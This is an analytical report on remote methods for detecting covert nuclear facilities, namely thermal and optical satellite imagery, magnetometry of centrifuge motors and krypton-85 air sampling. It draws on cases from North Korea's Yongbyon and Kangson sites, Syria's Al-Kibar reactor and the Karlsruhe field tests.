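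At North Korea's Yongbyon site, the river is often a better indicator of whether the older reactor is running than the reactor building. In January 2022, CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* found a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river. North Korea renovated the building's walls and roof in 2025. *Quick Take* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, reported that warm water kept flowing throughout the work. Since then, according to Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the building has shown no outward heat and has sometimes looked colder than the river. The likeliest explanation is insulation. If so, North Korea has concealed the building's heat but not the reactor's operation, because the discharge continues.

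A missing discharge can also indicate that a reactor has shut down. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports that the summer outflow from the site's newer, 100-megawatt reactor was last visible on 8 August 2025. The IAEA's director general separately said that the reactor had run steadily until early August and had probably been shut down since. The two accounts agree closely, although the images also show a brief outflow in November.

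### What sharper thermal satellites add

Commercial thermal images have improved a great deal since Bernstein's study. *SatVu*, a catalogue page from the image seller UP42, lists images at 3.5-metre resolution from the British company SatVu's HotSat satellites, with data from 2026 onwards. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the first images from HotSat-2 in May, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first from HotSat-3 in December.

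At a resolution of 3.5 metres, Habib's 500-square-metre plant would cover about 40 pixels. Bernstein had suggested ten as a rough minimum for detecting an operating plant, so resolution no longer rules out detecting small centrifuge halls. The remaining obstacle is thermal contrast. Bernstein assumed that the air under a diffusion plant's ceiling was at 60 °C, but centrifuge plants typically use chilled air and reject their heat through rooftop radiators or small cooling towers, as many ordinary buildings do. A sharper image would show which cooler was warm but would not identify the equipment it was cooling.

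SatVu's promotional examples also favour the technology, because they show sites that give off far more heat than a centrifuge hall. SatVu has publicised refineries, a gas plant and, in its *Use case*, the two Yongbyon reactors and their warm discharge.

Heat can be ambiguous even when a building's purpose is known, as at Yongbyon's centrifuge plant. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) noted increased heat there but could not tell whether it came from enrichment or maintenance, or whether the product was reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. In CSIS's comparison, the plant's thermal pattern was sometimes weak or indistinct in months of reported activity. Equipment can be more informative than temperature. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center’s UEP May Not Be Operating* (2021) cited the removal of the hall's last five cooling units as its reason for suspecting that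 the plant was not operating.

### Listening for centrifuge motors

Habib looked for a more distinctive trace of the same electricity, the magnetic field from the centrifuge motors. The motors run on alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains, about 4,000 cycles a second in Habib's model, so their magnetic field oscillates at an unusual rate. A sensitive magnetometer tuned to that rate might detect it.

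At this frequency and within a few kilometres, a motor's field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves one-eighth of the signal. The combined field of many motors grows only with the square root of their number, because the motors are out of step with one another and their fields partly cancel. A plant therefore needs 64 times as many centrifuges to double its detection range.

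Habib then compared the field with natural radio noise, most of which comes from lightning around the world. The results depend heavily on whether metal encloses the motors:

| Centrifuges | No casing | 10 mm aluminium casing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m – 1.4 km | 40–100 m |
| 1,000 | 1–2.1 km | 70–150 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4–3.1 km | 100–220 m |

In each range, the lower figure assumes noise levels measured in Colorado, and the higher assumes those measured in California. Neither includes noise from nearby factories or power lines. With a casing about 50 mm thick, the same as the aluminium tubes North Korea had ordered, the detection range fell below 10 metres.

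The model's only test was on a computer fan. Habib measured the fan's field at distances of up to 28 centimetres, and it fell almost exactly as predicted. This supports the cube law, but not the assumptions about real centrifuge motors and their casings. A second experiment was designed to detect a characteristic frequency leaking from a motor's frequency converter back into the power line. The measurements showed more noise across the spectrum but no distinctive peak, even about two feet away.

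The method might help inspectors who have reached the fence of a suspect building but cannot get in, if the motors are lightly enclosed and there is little electrical interference nearby. A sensor that works at 150 metres is not practical for searching a whole country.

### Finding the load among ordinary users

Analysts who lack a revealing photograph can estimate a hidden plant's power use by subtracting what a region's homes and known industries use from the total the region generates. CIA economists were trying this for the Urals while Reeves studied the photograph of the control room, but their managers doubted that it would ever give reliable figures.

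Errors in the totals carry over to the remainder. Suppose that ordinary users in a region consume 1,000 megawatts and that analysts know this to within 5 percent. The remainder is then uncertain by 50 megawatts. The Verkh Neyvinsk plant's consumption would be 20 times the error, and Lanzhou's at its final capacity would still be noticeable. Habib's centrifuge plant would use 0.2 megawatts, or 1/250 of the error. Analysts would need to know the region's ordinary consumption to within 0.02 percent just to make the error as small as the plant's consumption.

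Electricity records are more useful for a single building, where an inspector can compare the meter reading with the owner's explanation. If a supposed warehouse of 500 square metres draws 200 kilowatts day and night, the inspector has reason to ask why, although refrigeration or a room full of computers might explain it. The comparison is less helpful when consumption is low. A 30-kilowatt supply is far too small for a diffusion plant, but by the National Academies' figures it could run enough centrifuges to enrich uranium for about one bomb a year.

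## Finding and reading plants in satellite images

A meter reading helps only after someone has identified a building to investigate. Outsiders usually find such buildings in satellite images, and in a country that admits no inspectors, images are often the main evidence of what a building is for. From above, a centrifuge plant looks much like any other factory, so analysts rely on details such as when a building was built, how large it is, which known plants it resembles, what supplies its power and cooling, and how heavily it is guarded.

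### What the satellites record

Most of this work uses optical images, photographs taken in visible light. Their usefulness depends on resolution (the width of ground that one pixel covers) and revisit time (how soon a satellite can photograph the same place again). The sharpest commercial satellites have pixels of about 30 centimetres, enough to show a car or a cooling unit, but they mostly photograph places on request. The American company Planet Labs photographs nearly all the world's land every day, with pixels of about 3 metres. A hall 95 metres long and 24 metres wide would cover about 250 of those pixels. An analyst could see when its roof went on, but would need a sharper image to see the equipment outside.

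Optical satellites cannot photograph the ground at night or through cloud. Radar satellites can image it in both conditions because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Metal fences, pylons and vehicles return strong echoes. An analyst can also compare two passes to find disturbed ground, or ground that has sunk by a few centimetres. But radar images are harder to interpret, and neither kind of satellite can show what is under a metal roof.

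Hyperspectral sensors split reflected light into hundreds of narrow bands. Each mineral reflects these bands in its own pattern, so in principle a sensor could recognise uranium ore from orbit. Liu, Rodgers and colleagues (2019), in *Eyes on U*, looked for such a pattern at open-pit uranium mines, using images with 220 bands and 30-metre pixels, but did not find one because the ore contained too little uranium. Some newer commercial sensors have 5-metre pixels, which mix the ore with less of the surrounding ground, but the ore's low uranium content is still an obstacle.

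### A new building at Yongbyon

North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since 2009, so its Yongbyon complex is a good test of what images can reveal. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) dates the construction of a new building there almost step by step. On 9 December 2024, an image showed a grid of holes near the Radiochemical Laboratory, the site's reprocessing plant. By late January, workers had demolished an old building that stood among the holes, and analysts could see that the holes were foundations for a single large structure. The frame was up by 30 March, a roof covered the central hall by 10 April, and the exterior was finished by 26 May.

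Dating the work this closely matters because the floor plan is visible only until the roof goes on. For a few weeks in early 2025, the images showed a large central hall with rooms along its sides and ends. 38 North thought the pillars probably supported a suspended floor, since fast centrifuges need a floor free of vibration.

Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, measured the hall at about 95 by 24 metres. Its size and layout resembled those of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, south of Pyongyang, as photographed during construction in 2002. The first two halls of Yongbyon's older enrichment plant and the original halls at Kahuta in Pakistan are all 93 metres long. A. Q. Khan, who ran Kahuta, supplied North Korea with P-2 centrifuges in exchange for missiles. This could plausibly explain the match, since engineers who copy an arrangement of centrifuges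 may well copy the hall that fits it.

Such comparisons depend on measurements that are less exact than they look. 38 North put Kangson's main building at 116 by 47 metres, while CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) gave approximate dimensions of 115 by 52 metres. A hall is also easy to confuse with the building around it. The Independent gave the new building's full dimensions, 120 by 47 metres, as the size of its central hall. Anyone who estimated the number of centrifuges from that figure would start with two and a half times the hall's actual floor area.

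The next clues were outside the building, where CSIS's images from April 2026 showed a line of pylons bringing in power, a probable standby generator, fuel tanks and cooling units. A security wall enclosed about 21,000 square metres, compared with about 19,000 at Kangson. Vehicles, groups of people and objects beside the building had come and gone over the previous four months, which suggested that workers were still fitting out the interior.

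Some details did not fit an enrichment plant. CSIS asked why North Korea would build one beside its reprocessing laboratory, nearly 2 kilometres from its existing centrifuge halls. The site also lacked the monuments seen at Kangson. A guarded factory making something else could well have a generator, chillers and a wall. The case for enrichment was that all these features matched Kangson's and that the building stood inside a nuclear weapons complex. That case could be no stronger than the identification of Kangson, which had also begun with images of an unexplained building.

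The IAEA worded its own notice cautiously. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 9 June 2025, Rafael Grossi said the agency was monitoring a new building with "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant", but he did not say what it was for. By April 2026 the agency expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity, but Grossi told reporters that the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

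Images can show more about operation at the reprocessing laboratory next door, because its steam plant gives off visible emissions. In the same June 2025 statement, Grossi cited the steam plant's almost continuous operation as one sign that North Korea had been reprocessing fuel since late January. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that reprocessing plants use steam both early on, to strip out unwanted fission products, and after separating the plutonium, to treat the waste. Steam is therefore better evidence that a campaign is under way than of how far it has progressed. The institute based its estimate of 4 to 6 kg of plutonium from that campaign on what is known about the reactor that supplied the fuel.

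### What North Korea's own photographs added

On 3 June 2026, North Korean media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a new centrifuge plant. Five days later, the IAEA said the interior was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). In a report dated 28 August and released in September, the agency compared the photographs with images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The photographs indicated cascades on both floors, and the agency judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

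Satellite images had provided the plant's location, dates and dimensions, and details of its power, cooling and security. Information about the centrifuges, including their arrangement and their presence on both floors, came from North Korea. North Korea also provided this kind of information about the earlier plants. State media published photographs of one enrichment hall in September 2024. The Star's *Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say* (2024) reports that the NK Pro analyst Colin Zwirko matched them to Kangson. State media then published photographs of Yongbyon's older plant in January 2025.

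VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* suggests how much those two sets of photographs narrowed estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium. Before them, VERTIC, a London group that specialises in treaty verification, estimated that North Korea might have made between 280 kg and 2.1 tonnes by the end of 2023. Afterwards, it estimated that production could have reached 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The top of the range went from more than seven times the bottom to less than one and a half times.

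However, North Korea chose what to photograph, and it has an interest in looking well armed. Analysts can check whether a room in a photograph fits a building seen in satellite images, but not whether the machines in the room work.

### Estimating output from floor area

An analyst who knows a hall's floor area can divide it by the area each centrifuge takes up in similar halls to get the number of machines. The machines' combined separative work determines how much the plant can make.

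Lewis and Lair did this for the new building in June 2025, a year before the photographs appeared. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* (Lair and Lewis 2025), which presents the same analysis with fuller tables, gives 0.5 to 0.7 square metres per centrifuge for the older North Korean halls. The new hall had 2,280 square metres on one floor. Lewis and Lair assumed 164 centrifuges per cascade and 4 SWU a year per centrifuge, and calculated three cases for how tightly North Korea might have packed the floor. VERTIC made a separate estimate after the photographs appeared, which Open Nuclear Network summarises in *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*.

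| Case | Cascades | Centrifuges | Weapon-grade uranium per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floor, loosely packed (2025) | 24 | 3,936 | 73 kg |
| One floor, middle case (2025) | 28 | 4,592 | 85 kg |
| One floor, tightly packed (2025) | 32 | 5,248 | 98 kg |
| Two floors, after the photographs (2026) | 28 | 9,184 | about 160 kg |

The middle 2025 case and the 2026 estimate have the same number of cascades, but VERTIC puts twice as many machines in each. The floor area gives some reason to prefer the higher count. If the upper floor is as large as the lower one, 4,592 machines would have about one square metre each, more than in any of the older halls. VERTIC's 9,184 would have 0.5 square metres each, the same as in the most tightly packed older hall. The floor area is not decisive, because North Korea may have left part of the building empty. The IAEA said it could not confirm how many centrifuges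 each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much they run, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

Analysts also disagree about the performance of each machine. Members of an American delegation that saw Yongbyon's first hall in 2010 recall about 2,000 centrifuges with a combined capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU each. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), they judged the newer machines only modestly better. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) interpreted the same photographs as showing a more advanced design. VERTIC found that the machines looked consistent with the European G-2, which Pakistan copied as the P-2, and assumed 3.7 to 4.7 SWU each.

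Keeping the 28 cascades but varying the number of machines in each and the output per machine gives a reasonable range. Lewis and Lair's figures imply about 216 SWU per kilogram of product. With 164 machines per cascade and 3.7 SWU per machine, the plant would make about 79 kg a year. With 328 machines and 4.7 SWU, it would make about 200 kg. The range is roughly three to seven significant quantities of 90 percent enriched uranium a year. Both figures assume that every machine runs all year and that North Korea makes only weapon-grade material, though it could use some of the capacity to make fuel for its newer reactor.

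National estimates can agree more closely than their component estimates. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports VERTIC's national total as 90,900 SWU, or about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Without the new plant, VERTIC's figure would be about 215 kg, close to the 232 kg that Lewis and Lair gave for the older halls. Most of the disagreement is therefore about one building whose location, outline and construction dates are well known.

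### An extension with no clear purpose

In mid-September 2026, North Korea began extending the older enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Zwirko (2026) had reported the work from Planet Labs images by 29 September, in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*. The IAEA announced it on 18 November, some weeks after the extension was externally complete, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

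*Keeping up with the Kangs* (Lair, 2026) describes the extension as L-shaped, 8 to 10 metres wide, and covering the plant's original main entrance. Its purpose isn't clear from the images, but Lair and two colleagues think it is more likely to be for centrifuges than for offices, storage or new equipment, even though it adjoins control and support rooms, which makes it an awkward place for centrifuges. Images taken as the roof went on showed no internal walls, which offices would normally need, and North Korea had already fitted 12 cascades into a similarly narrow annex at Kangson.

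If they are right, the extension might hold another 12 cascades and add about 37 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Lair's table includes that amount in a national total of 354 kg, even though the text leaves the extension's purpose open. About a tenth of the total therefore depends on how one interprets an empty room.

### Syria's disguised reactor

Analysts knew what sort of site Yongbyon was, but they didn't know what was at Al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Syria began building a reactor there in about 2001, of the same gas-cooled, graphite-moderated type as Yongbyon's older reactor. Its builders disguised the building's outline so that it no longer looked like the North Korean one. They also placed it in a dry valley near the Euphrates and left out the conspicuous defences that usually surround a sensitive site.

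American analysts found the building in satellite images while searching the region for a suspected joint project between Syria and North Korea. They could see that it was large and odd but could not tell what it was. They learned its purpose in 2007 from photographs Israel had obtained, taken at ground level and inside the building, which showed parts of a reactor closely resembling Yongbyon's. Israel bombed the site that September, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

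The Al-Kibar reactor shows a further limit to the National Academies' view that a secret production reactor is practically impossible to hide. A reactor gives off no heat until it runs, and Syria kept this reactor's purpose out of public view for about six years of construction.

The two cases also show why a missing feature is only weak evidence that a site is not used for weapons production. At Yongbyon, the wall, pylons and cooling units all supported the enrichment explanation. Al-Kibar, however, had no security fence, so an analyst who required one would have wrongly ruled it out.

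### Uranium mines and mills

Uranium mines and mills are easier to find than to distinguish from those for other metals. An open pit is visible from orbit whatever is being mined. At an underground mine, little is visible beyond the waste heaps and surface equipment. In a third method, in-situ leaching, miners dissolve the uranium underground and pump the liquid up through boreholes. Liu and colleagues note that the boreholes are hard to see, though roads, ponds and a processing plant may reveal the operation.

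Uranium mills are more distinctive than mines. *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites From Open Source Satellite Images* compared images of 13 known mills with the chemical steps at each one. The most commonly visible feature was the counter-current decantation unit, a series of large tanks that removes solids from the liquid after acid or another chemical has dissolved the uranium. Every mill also showed some sign of the dissolving step, such as leaching tanks, acid storage or heaps of sulphur. Ion-exchange columns, which extract uranium from the liquid, are easy to recognise. Liu and colleagues consider them a strong indicator because producers of other metals rarely use them.

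Copper mills are the most likely source of false alarms, since some of them follow the same sequence of steps as uranium mills. These copper mills then use electric current to recover the metal in a large electrowinning plant, so an analyst who sees such a plant can usually rule out a mill that produces only uranium. The plant doesn't rule out uranium production altogether, because some sites, such as Olympic Dam in Australia, produce both metals. The study turned these rules into a decision tree, but 13 mills are a small sample for judging how often the tree would misidentify a mill.

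Near-infrared images can help distinguish algae from chemical runoff. A green patch on a lake near North Korea's Pyongsan mill looked as if it might be algae. Healthy vegetation reflects near-infrared light strongly and appears red in processed images, as the surrounding fields did. The patch stayed green, so Liu and colleagues concluded that it was probably chemical runoff from the mill.

Analysts can also estimate a mill's output from the number and size of its decantation tanks, if they know how rich the ore is. They can use this to check the centrifuge estimates. Pyongsan can process an estimated 750 to 1,200 tonnes of ore a day. A year at the maximum rate would yield enough uranium for one load of fuel for Yongbyon's older reactor and about 100 kg of highly enriched uranium. VERTIC estimates that the centrifuges could make nearly four times that much highly enriched uranium. Unless North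 Korea has large stocks, other sources of uranium or little need for new reactor fuel, it may now have more centrifuges than it can keep supplied.

### Solid-fuel missile plants

Factories that make solid-fuel rocket motors are easier to recognise than centrifuge plants because the propellant can explode. Designers put mixing, casting and curing in separate small buildings, well apart and often surrounded by earth banks, so that an accident in one doesn't destroy the next. This layout is visible even in fairly coarse images. Many plants also have a test stand, where engineers clamp a motor down and fire it, leaving scorch marks on the ground.

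In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California identified a probable plant of this kind near al-Dawadmi in Saudi Arabia, partly from its test stand. The images at the time did not show whether the plant was producing anything. In 2021, the researchers found a pit where operators were burning waste propellant, which was much better evidence of production.

Plants that make commercial explosives or motors for space rockets use the same layout, so it is more reliable evidence of hazardous materials than of weapons production. Final assembly is even harder to see. In June 2026, state media showed Kim Jong Un in a factory with some 80 short-range missile bodies awaiting completion. A satellite image would have shown only the roof. Drone production is harder still to detect, because many drones are small enough to assemble in ordinary workshops and don't require widely spaced buildings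 or a motor test stand.

### Underground sites

Putting a plant underground hides its floor plan, its dimensions and most of its equipment, but not the digging. Excavating a cavern with the same floor area as the new Yongbyon hall and a ceiling 8 metres high would mean removing about 18,000 cubic metres of rock, which would swell to roughly 27,000 when broken. Piled 5 metres deep, the broken rock would cover about 5,500 square metres, nearly the footprint of the entire Yongbyon building. Satellites can also see tunnel entrances, new roads, power lines and ventilation shafts.

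An analyst can estimate the size of a tunnel complex from its waste rock, but the rock gives almost no indication of what the tunnels are for. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumch'ang-ni, but American inspectors who visited the following year found unfinished and mostly empty tunnels. CSIS cites the episode as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear without an inspection on the ground. Years of excavation at Iran's Fordow site showed much the same outward signs but did lead to an enrichment plant. Analysts now face a similar problem with the tunnels at Isfahan.

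### Watching a site and searching a country

Kangson's main building went up in the open and was finished in 2003. Lewis and Lair credit their Middlebury colleagues with first publicly identifying it, in 2018. Commercial images were available for most of the fifteen years before any outsider publicly recognised the plant. At Yongbyon, by contrast, analysts reported the 2026 extension within about two weeks.

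This difference comes mostly from what the analyst already knows about the site, not from the sensors. An analyst watching Yongbyon has years of earlier images, so any new hole stands out. Nuclear work is also a likely explanation for a large new building there, whereas in an industrial suburb it would be one of the least likely. Knowing what the neighbouring buildings are for helps too. But location alone does not establish a building's purpose. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, reported on 3 December that work had begun on another large facility beside the main reactor. Zwirko thought it was probably connected with Kim's call for more nuclear material, which still leaves several possible uses.

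Searching all of North Korea means examining about 120,000 square kilometres, so software is the obvious tool. Some programs classify an image pixel by pixel. Others first group the pixels into objects, such as tanks or ponds, and compare their shape, texture and colour with known examples. Liu and colleagues reported that the object-based approach tended to detect change more accurately. They thought such programs could find unknown uranium mines and mills, but gave no detection probability or false-alarm rate.

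In one of the better measured tests, researchers at the University of Missouri in 2017 used neural networks to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites rather than weapons plants. People who reviewed the software's suggestions and made the final decision worked about eighty times faster than people searching unaided, with roughly the same accuracy of about 90 percent.

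Software and sensors have improved greatly since then, but that result would not carry over directly to centrifuge plants. China's missile sites followed a recognisable pattern, and there were plenty to train on. Only a few dozen enrichment plants of any kind are known worldwide, and a small one can occupy any suitable building. The published accounts of the Yongbyon finds in 2025 and 2026 describe analysts monitoring a known complex, and none gives an error rate for an automated search.

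Detecting change is a more realistic job for the software. It can flag new foundations, excavation or cooling equipment across a region, and people can then work out the purpose. This works best during construction, when the floor plan is exposed. If a state installs centrifuges in an existing warehouse, there may be no construction to detect.

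## Sampling the air for escaping gases and particles

Satellite images may show no change when a plant is set up inside an existing warehouse, but the plant can still release gases or particles into the air. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can sometimes detect more than 100 kilometres away. Centrifuge enrichment releases almost nothing, so researchers have looked instead for particles from the conversion plants that supply it.

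Air sampling is needed to detect reprocessing because a reprocessing plant can look like any other factory. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) notes that nobody has identified the plant where Syria would have separated plutonium from the Al-Kibar reactor's fuel.

### Why krypton-85 escapes

Krypton-85 is a fission product, and almost all of it stays in the fuel until workers cut the fuel open and dissolve it for reprocessing. Roß (2010), in *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport*, reports that less than 1 percent of the krypton escapes from intact fuel rods. Cutting releases another 2 to 6 percent, and dissolving releases the rest.

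Krypton is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything. It passes through the filters that stop most other fission products, and rain does not wash it out of the air. According to Schoeppner, a plant that reprocesses enough fuel to yield 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium typically releases about 110 terabecquerels (TBq) of krypton-85, or 110 trillion radioactive decays per second. The next largest release is tritium, at about 1 TBq, while less than two millionths of a TBq of plutonium-239 escapes.

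A reprocessing plant could capture the krypton, and laboratories have trapped at least 99 percent of the gas. But the equipment is costly and hard to run, and a fault could release the stored gas all at once. Schoeppner knew of no reprocessing plant that used such a system routinely.

The amount of krypton-85 released rises with plutonium output because the same irradiation produces both. Fuel irradiated briefly to make weapons-grade plutonium contains roughly 14 to 17 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, while newly discharged fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains at least 32 TBq per kilogram. An analyst who measured a plant's entire release without knowing which type of fuel it came from could therefore misjudge the plutonium output by a factor of two or more. The fuel's age matters less because krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.8 years.

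During the Cold War, British aircraft secretly collected air high over the Soviet Union so that laboratories could measure the krypton-85 in it. In the 1980s, independent American scientists subtracted the krypton-85 released by known American reprocessing from the total in the atmosphere and used the remainder to estimate the Soviet plutonium stockpile. The method worked because two countries accounted for most of the gas. Estimating a national total is also much easier than finding one small plant.

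### The Karlsruhe measurements

The best-known field test took place around a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany. For two and a half years between 1985 and 1988, researchers took weekly air samples at several distances and compared them with the plant's operations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* (2007) gives the results:

| Distance | Chance that a weekly sample detected 4 kg of plutonium a week | Smallest detectable output of weapons-grade plutonium |
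|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

The two right-hand columns are not directly comparable, because the last one gives the smallest output the instruments could have detected, not how often they would have detected it. The percentages slightly overstate the method's performance, because the Karlsruhe fuel released about 28 TBq per kilogram of plutonium. A plant separating weapons-grade plutonium would have to process about 8 kg a week to emit as much.

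Distance was not the only reason for the poor result at 130 km. That station lay up the Rhine valley, against the prevailing wind.

The experimenters put the false alarm rate below 3.5 percent at distances up to 40 km, while Roß gives 2.1 percent at 5 km and 9.9 percent at 40 km for the same experiment. At 40 km, a station taking weekly samples would produce about two false alarms a year at the first rate and five at Roß's. Inspectors watching a single suspect plant could tolerate either rate, but a network of a hundred stations would produce hundreds of false alarms a year.

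### From plutonium to a reading on an instrument

Suppose a hidden plant separates 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, one significant quantity, over 30 days. At 14 TBq per kilogram, it releases:

8 × 14 TBq ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 43 million becquerels per second

To find the concentration downwind, the analyst multiplies the amount released by a dilution factor, which is the concentration produced by each unit of release. Measurements from Japan imply a value for this factor. Kemp and Schlosser (2008) studied air samples from Tsukuba, 60 km from the Tokai reprocessing plant, in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*. They recommended counting a sample as a detection only if it exceeded the background by at least 0.14 becquerels per cubic metre, which in theory would give one false alarm in 2,000 samples.

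At that threshold, a plant separating 300 grams of weapons-grade plutonium a day would have had a 50 percent chance of detection. It would emit about 49 million becquerels per second, so in the median sample the dilution factor must have been about 0.14 ÷ 49 million, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ seconds per cubic metre. The hidden plant would then add:

43 million × 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.12 becquerels per cubic metre

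This falls just short of the limit, and the weather could easily put the result on either side of it. Kemp and Schlosser's other figures show this effect, with a 10 percent chance of detecting 100 grams a day and an 80 percent chance of detecting 900 grams. The first three rows below use the same arithmetic. The last row uses Kemp's 2008 model of a plume from a conversion plant, which assumed winter weather in Texas.

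| Sampling conditions | Dilution factor (s/m³) | Krypton-85 added by the hidden plant (Bq/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km, best tenth of samples | at least 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ | at least 0.37 |
| 60 km, median sample | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 |
| 60 km, worst fifth of samples | at most 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | at most 0.04 |
| 200–300 km, inside a favourable plume | about 1 × 10⁻⁹ | about 0.04 |

At 60 km, a single weekly sample has slightly less than an even chance of detecting the plant. Four samples over the month would together have a roughly 90 percent chance if each week's weather were independent of the last. At 200 to 300 km, the krypton is well below the detection limit even inside the plume.

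If the plant captured 99 percent of its krypton, separating about 1.9 kg of plutonium a week would release only as much krypton as separating 19 grams without capture. By the Karlsruhe figures, a detector within a kilometre could still pick up that release, but one 5 km away could not.

### The background from declared plants

Decades of reprocessing have left krypton-85 throughout the atmosphere. In 2010 the baseline was about 1.36 becquerels per cubic metre in the Northern Hemisphere, so the hidden plant in the example would raise the reading at 60 km by about 9 percent. A steady baseline would be fairly easy to subtract. Fresh plumes are harder to account for because they make the concentration rise and fall with the wind.

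The French plant at La Hague is the largest source of krypton. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* estimates its annual release at 226,000 TBq. At that rate, La Hague emits as much krypton in four and a half hours as the hidden plant does in its 30-day campaign.

Kemp and Schlosser's detection limit of 0.14 becquerels was 3.4 times the normal variation at Tsukuba, where the air was unusually steady. Schoeppner classes variation of 0.05 to 0.5 becquerels as medium. If the variation were 0.2 becquerels, the same rule would give a limit of 0.68. That is more than five times what the hidden plant adds to the median sample at 60 km, and even the best tenth of samples might not reveal the plant.

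The field results agree. At Karlsruhe, which lay downwind of French and British plants, a station 39 km away had a 40 percent chance of detecting a plant separating 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a week. At Tsukuba, one and a half times as far away, the chance was 50 percent for about 2 kg a week. A table in Schoeppner's 2018 report lists minimum detectable rates of 6,300 grams a week for Tsukuba and 1,000 grams for the most distant Karlsruhe station, but these figures are not comparable and do not show that detection was easier at Karlsruhe. The Tsukuba figure, equal to 900 grams a day, is the rate that gave an 80 percent chance of detection, while the Karlsruhe figures are for the faintest detectable signal.

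In *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) estimated that recent emissions from declared plants seriously hamper detection on about 40 percent of the world's land. They simulated a hidden plant in central France and found that its effect was lost among background fluctuations. A similar plant in South America was detectable over a large area. One in the Great Plains of North America was hard to detect even without a declared plant nearby, because strong, steady winds diluted its plume.

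Operators could help by reporting their emissions daily, which would let analysts predict the declared plumes and subtract them. Ending reprocessing would help more, though slowly. Schoeppner estimates that a search would need about 40 percent as many air samples as today after ten years without emissions, and 10 percent as many after thirty.

### Fixed stations or random samples

Fixed stations work well around a plant whose location is known. For Israel's reprocessing plant at Dimona, Schoeppner found that two or three stations in the most common wind directions could monitor for reprocessing almost continuously. A more distant detector, across the border in south-western Jordan, would detect reprocessing on only about 10 percent of days, assuming that the plant separates 18 kg of plutonium a year.

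North Korea's Yongbyon plant is harder to monitor from abroad because the surrounding terrain and winds tend to keep its plumes inside the country. If the plant were separating one significant quantity of plutonium every two months, a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, might notice it on 15 percent of the days when it was releasing krypton. In the 1990s, Russian intelligence installed CIA-supplied equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, probably to measure krypton-85.

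Detecting small reprocessing plants across a whole region would take many stations, because the krypton they release becomes indistinguishable from the background within a few hundred kilometres. An area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States or China, would need around 110 stations spaced 300 km apart, or 1,000 spaced 100 km apart. The global network that monitors for nuclear tests needs only about 40 stations for radioactive xenon, because xenon decays within days or weeks and leaves little background.

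The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated in 2007 that an automatic station would cost about $1 million to build and $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run. The sparser network would therefore cost about $110 million to build, and the denser one $1 billion. With the sparser network, a plant could be 150 km or more from the nearest station, and at that distance the krypton in the worked example would usually be below the detection limit.

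Schoeppner proposed taking air samples at random places instead, using aircraft or drones. The important quantity is the plant's footprint, the area in which its krypton is detectable at a given time. If the footprint is a and the search area is A, the chance that at least one of n samples falls inside it is:

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ

For a plant separating 8 kg a month, the average footprint is about 23,000 square kilometres. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, one sample has a 0.23 percent chance of landing inside it. A thousand samples give a 90 percent chance that at least one will. Collecting them in the 30 days the plant takes to separate one significant quantity requires about 33 samples a day.

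Schoeppner's own figure is higher, at about 50 samples a day. This is close to the result of detailed simulations of ten Middle Eastern countries covering 9.8 million square kilometres, in which individual footprints ranged from half to twice the average. The requirement also depends on how fast the plant works. A plant that took a year to separate 8 kg might have a footprint under 1,000 square kilometres, so finding it could require about 150 samples a day. With 50 a day, the chance of finding it would be only about 50 percent.

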